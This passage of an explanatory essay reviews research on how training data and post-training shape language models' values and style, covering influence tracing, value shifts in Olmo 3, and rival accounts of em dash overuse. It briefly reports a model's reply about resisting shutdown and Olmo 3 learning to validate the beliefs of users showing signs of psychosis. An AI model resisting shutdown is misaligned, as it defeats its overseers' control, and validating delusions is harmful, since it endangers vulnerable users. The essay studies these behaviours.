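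The team calculated influence through only one of the two main types of layer in the network and could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, so it probably missed some passages with more influence than those it found. The reply about shutdown came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence calculations used the pretrained model, so they left out any influence from post-training examples. The estimates also fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a passage appeared in the opposite order.

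*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study of Olmo 3, raises the more general objection that every behaviour has a most influential document. The team found that, after preference training, Olmo 3 had learned to validate the beliefs of users who showed signs of psychosis. A different tracing method gave its highest score to a preference pair that rewarded going along with a request and its lowest to a pair that rewarded refusal. The first pair seems to explain the behaviour, but the ranking could not explain why examples of that kind prevailed over examples of the second. For the same reason, finding Hal at the top of a list does not tell us whether a model with more science fiction in its mixture would resist shutdown more often.

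### When Olmo 3's values changed

The same study therefore tried to predict changes in values from a whole dataset. The team first measured Olmo 3's values at five points, beginning with the base model. The test has 43,960 requests, each involving a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the team combined these pairwise results into a ranking of the values.

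The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on thinking traces, and least during reinforcement learning, which for this model used only tasks with checkable answers. Fine-tuning moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again.

Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found the same political leanings in the Olmo 3 base model as in its later versions, but the two tests measure different things. A base model tends to comply with harmful requests, so teaching it to refuse changes many values at once, while its stance on free childcare can stay the same. Pretraining may therefore have a more lasting influence on stances that post-training does not target than on behaviour that it does, though two tests of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule.

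In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter paper from the same project, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes during DPO without training the model. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's internal state on the rejected answer from its state on the preferred one, then measured how closely the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value. Predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

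A drop in refusals explains most of that success. DPO made Olmo 3 refuse less often, and many values in the test, such as respect for intellectual property, showed up mainly as refusals, so a method that detected only that drop would have predicted much of the change. The team wrote a second version of the test with requests that rarely lead to refusal, and safety-related values still tended to change together. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the overall prediction results as "somewhat inconclusive".

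These predictions concern post-training data, which are far smaller than a pretraining corpus and consist of answers written for an assistant. The method has no obvious equivalent for a novel or a forum thread, because neither comes with a rejected alternative. *Value Drifts* (2025), another study of how values change during post-training, also does not examine pretraining, though it accepts that some values may originate there. Researchers still lack even a rough way to predict how a pretraining domain will change a model's values without training a model.

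### The em dash and undisclosed mixtures

Most people who speculate about where a model's style comes from have neither its training text nor its base version, so they must argue from the finished assistant. The best-known case is the em dash, which many readers now treat as a sign of AI writing. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, proposes that models learned to overuse them from old books. A study he cites found that dashes in English peaked at about 0.35% of the word count around 1860, compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades. He also notes that GPT-3.5 did not overuse the em dash, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many. Between the two releases, AI companies began to scan printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar and that the scanned books were older than the pirated ones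 it had used before.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured the habit by asking twelve assistants to write essays on everyday topics, usually ten per model. For comparison, an article published by McGill University gives the rate in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web text used to train early GPT models. The table converts all the figures to the same unit.

| Text | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
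|---|---|
| English around 1860 | about 3.5 |
| English in recent decades | 2.5 to 2.75 |
| OpenWebText | 1.6 |
| Eight published essays by people | 3.2 on average, from 0.3 to 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.5 |

The counts may use slightly different definitions of a dash, but the differences are large enough to cast doubt on the simple form of the conjecture. Even a model trained entirely on text from 1860 would use about 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words if it reproduced the average rate, and GPT-4.1 used three times as many. Older books could still contribute if the model imitates particular books or essays with far more dashes than average, as the source-inference account allows. But then it's odd that the model copies their punctuation and so little of their vocabulary,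 and Goedecke himself wonders why AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*.

Preference training is a serious rival explanation. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his team added more em dashes because users liked them. If so, OpenAI could have produced the habit without changing its pretraining mixture. Some people have suggested that paid raters in Africa preferred dashes because the local English uses many of them. Goedecke checked a collection of Nigerian English and found only about 0.2 dashes per 1,000 words, which counts against that suggestion.

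Freeburg offers a third account, in which the em dash habit begins with Markdown, the plain-text formatting common on GitHub and Reddit. Markdown uses dashes and similar marks to separate parts of a document. Freeburg suggests that models learn to mark these boundaries and, when they have to write plain prose, use the em dash because it is the only such mark still available. Post-training then strengthens or suppresses the tendency.

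To test this, Freeburg told the models to avoid Markdown. Headings and bullet points almost disappeared, but GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 dashes per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.2. Freeburg considers both results consistent with the theory because post-training differs between companies, but concedes that a theory that fits both is hard to test. The paper's comparison of a base model with an assistant is also very small. The Llama base model wrote four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the assistant wrote none in about 9,200. If both used em dashes at the same underlying rate, all four would fall in the base model's text about one time in twenty.

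Maria Sukhareva's explanation of models' em dash habit, reported in StatsChat (2025), combines the influence of older books with the claim that a dash takes fewer tokens than other ways of setting off a remark. Goedecke replies that a comma would often be just as short. Lamba, in *The Optionality Trap*, thinks most of the proposed explanations are probably partly true. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which studies the mark's spread in medical preprints, leaves open whether the habit came from edited prose in the training data, rewards for clearly separated ideas, or both.

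Outsiders can't settle the question because testing each explanation requires something the companies keep private. To test the book conjecture, outsiders would need to know how much old prose GPT-4o trained on and when OpenAI added it. To separate the effects of pretraining and preference training, they would need the base model. If it already wrote ten dashes per 1,000 words, preference training could not have started the habit. GPT-5.4 largely lost the habit that GPT-4.1 had, but both the pretraining data and the post-training may have changed between the two models.

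Olmo 3 would allow a partial test of whether scanned books cause heavy em dash use, since the Allen Institute for AI has released its data and the model at each stage. Its pretraining mixture has no separate source of trade books, so heavy use of em dashes before midtraining would show that scanned books are not a necessary cause. The version after midtraining would be less informative, because the midtraining mixture includes reasoning text written by GPT-4.1, which had the highest rate of em dashes among Freeburg's twelve models. Even before midtraining, some of Olmo 3's em dash use may come from AI-written pages on the web.
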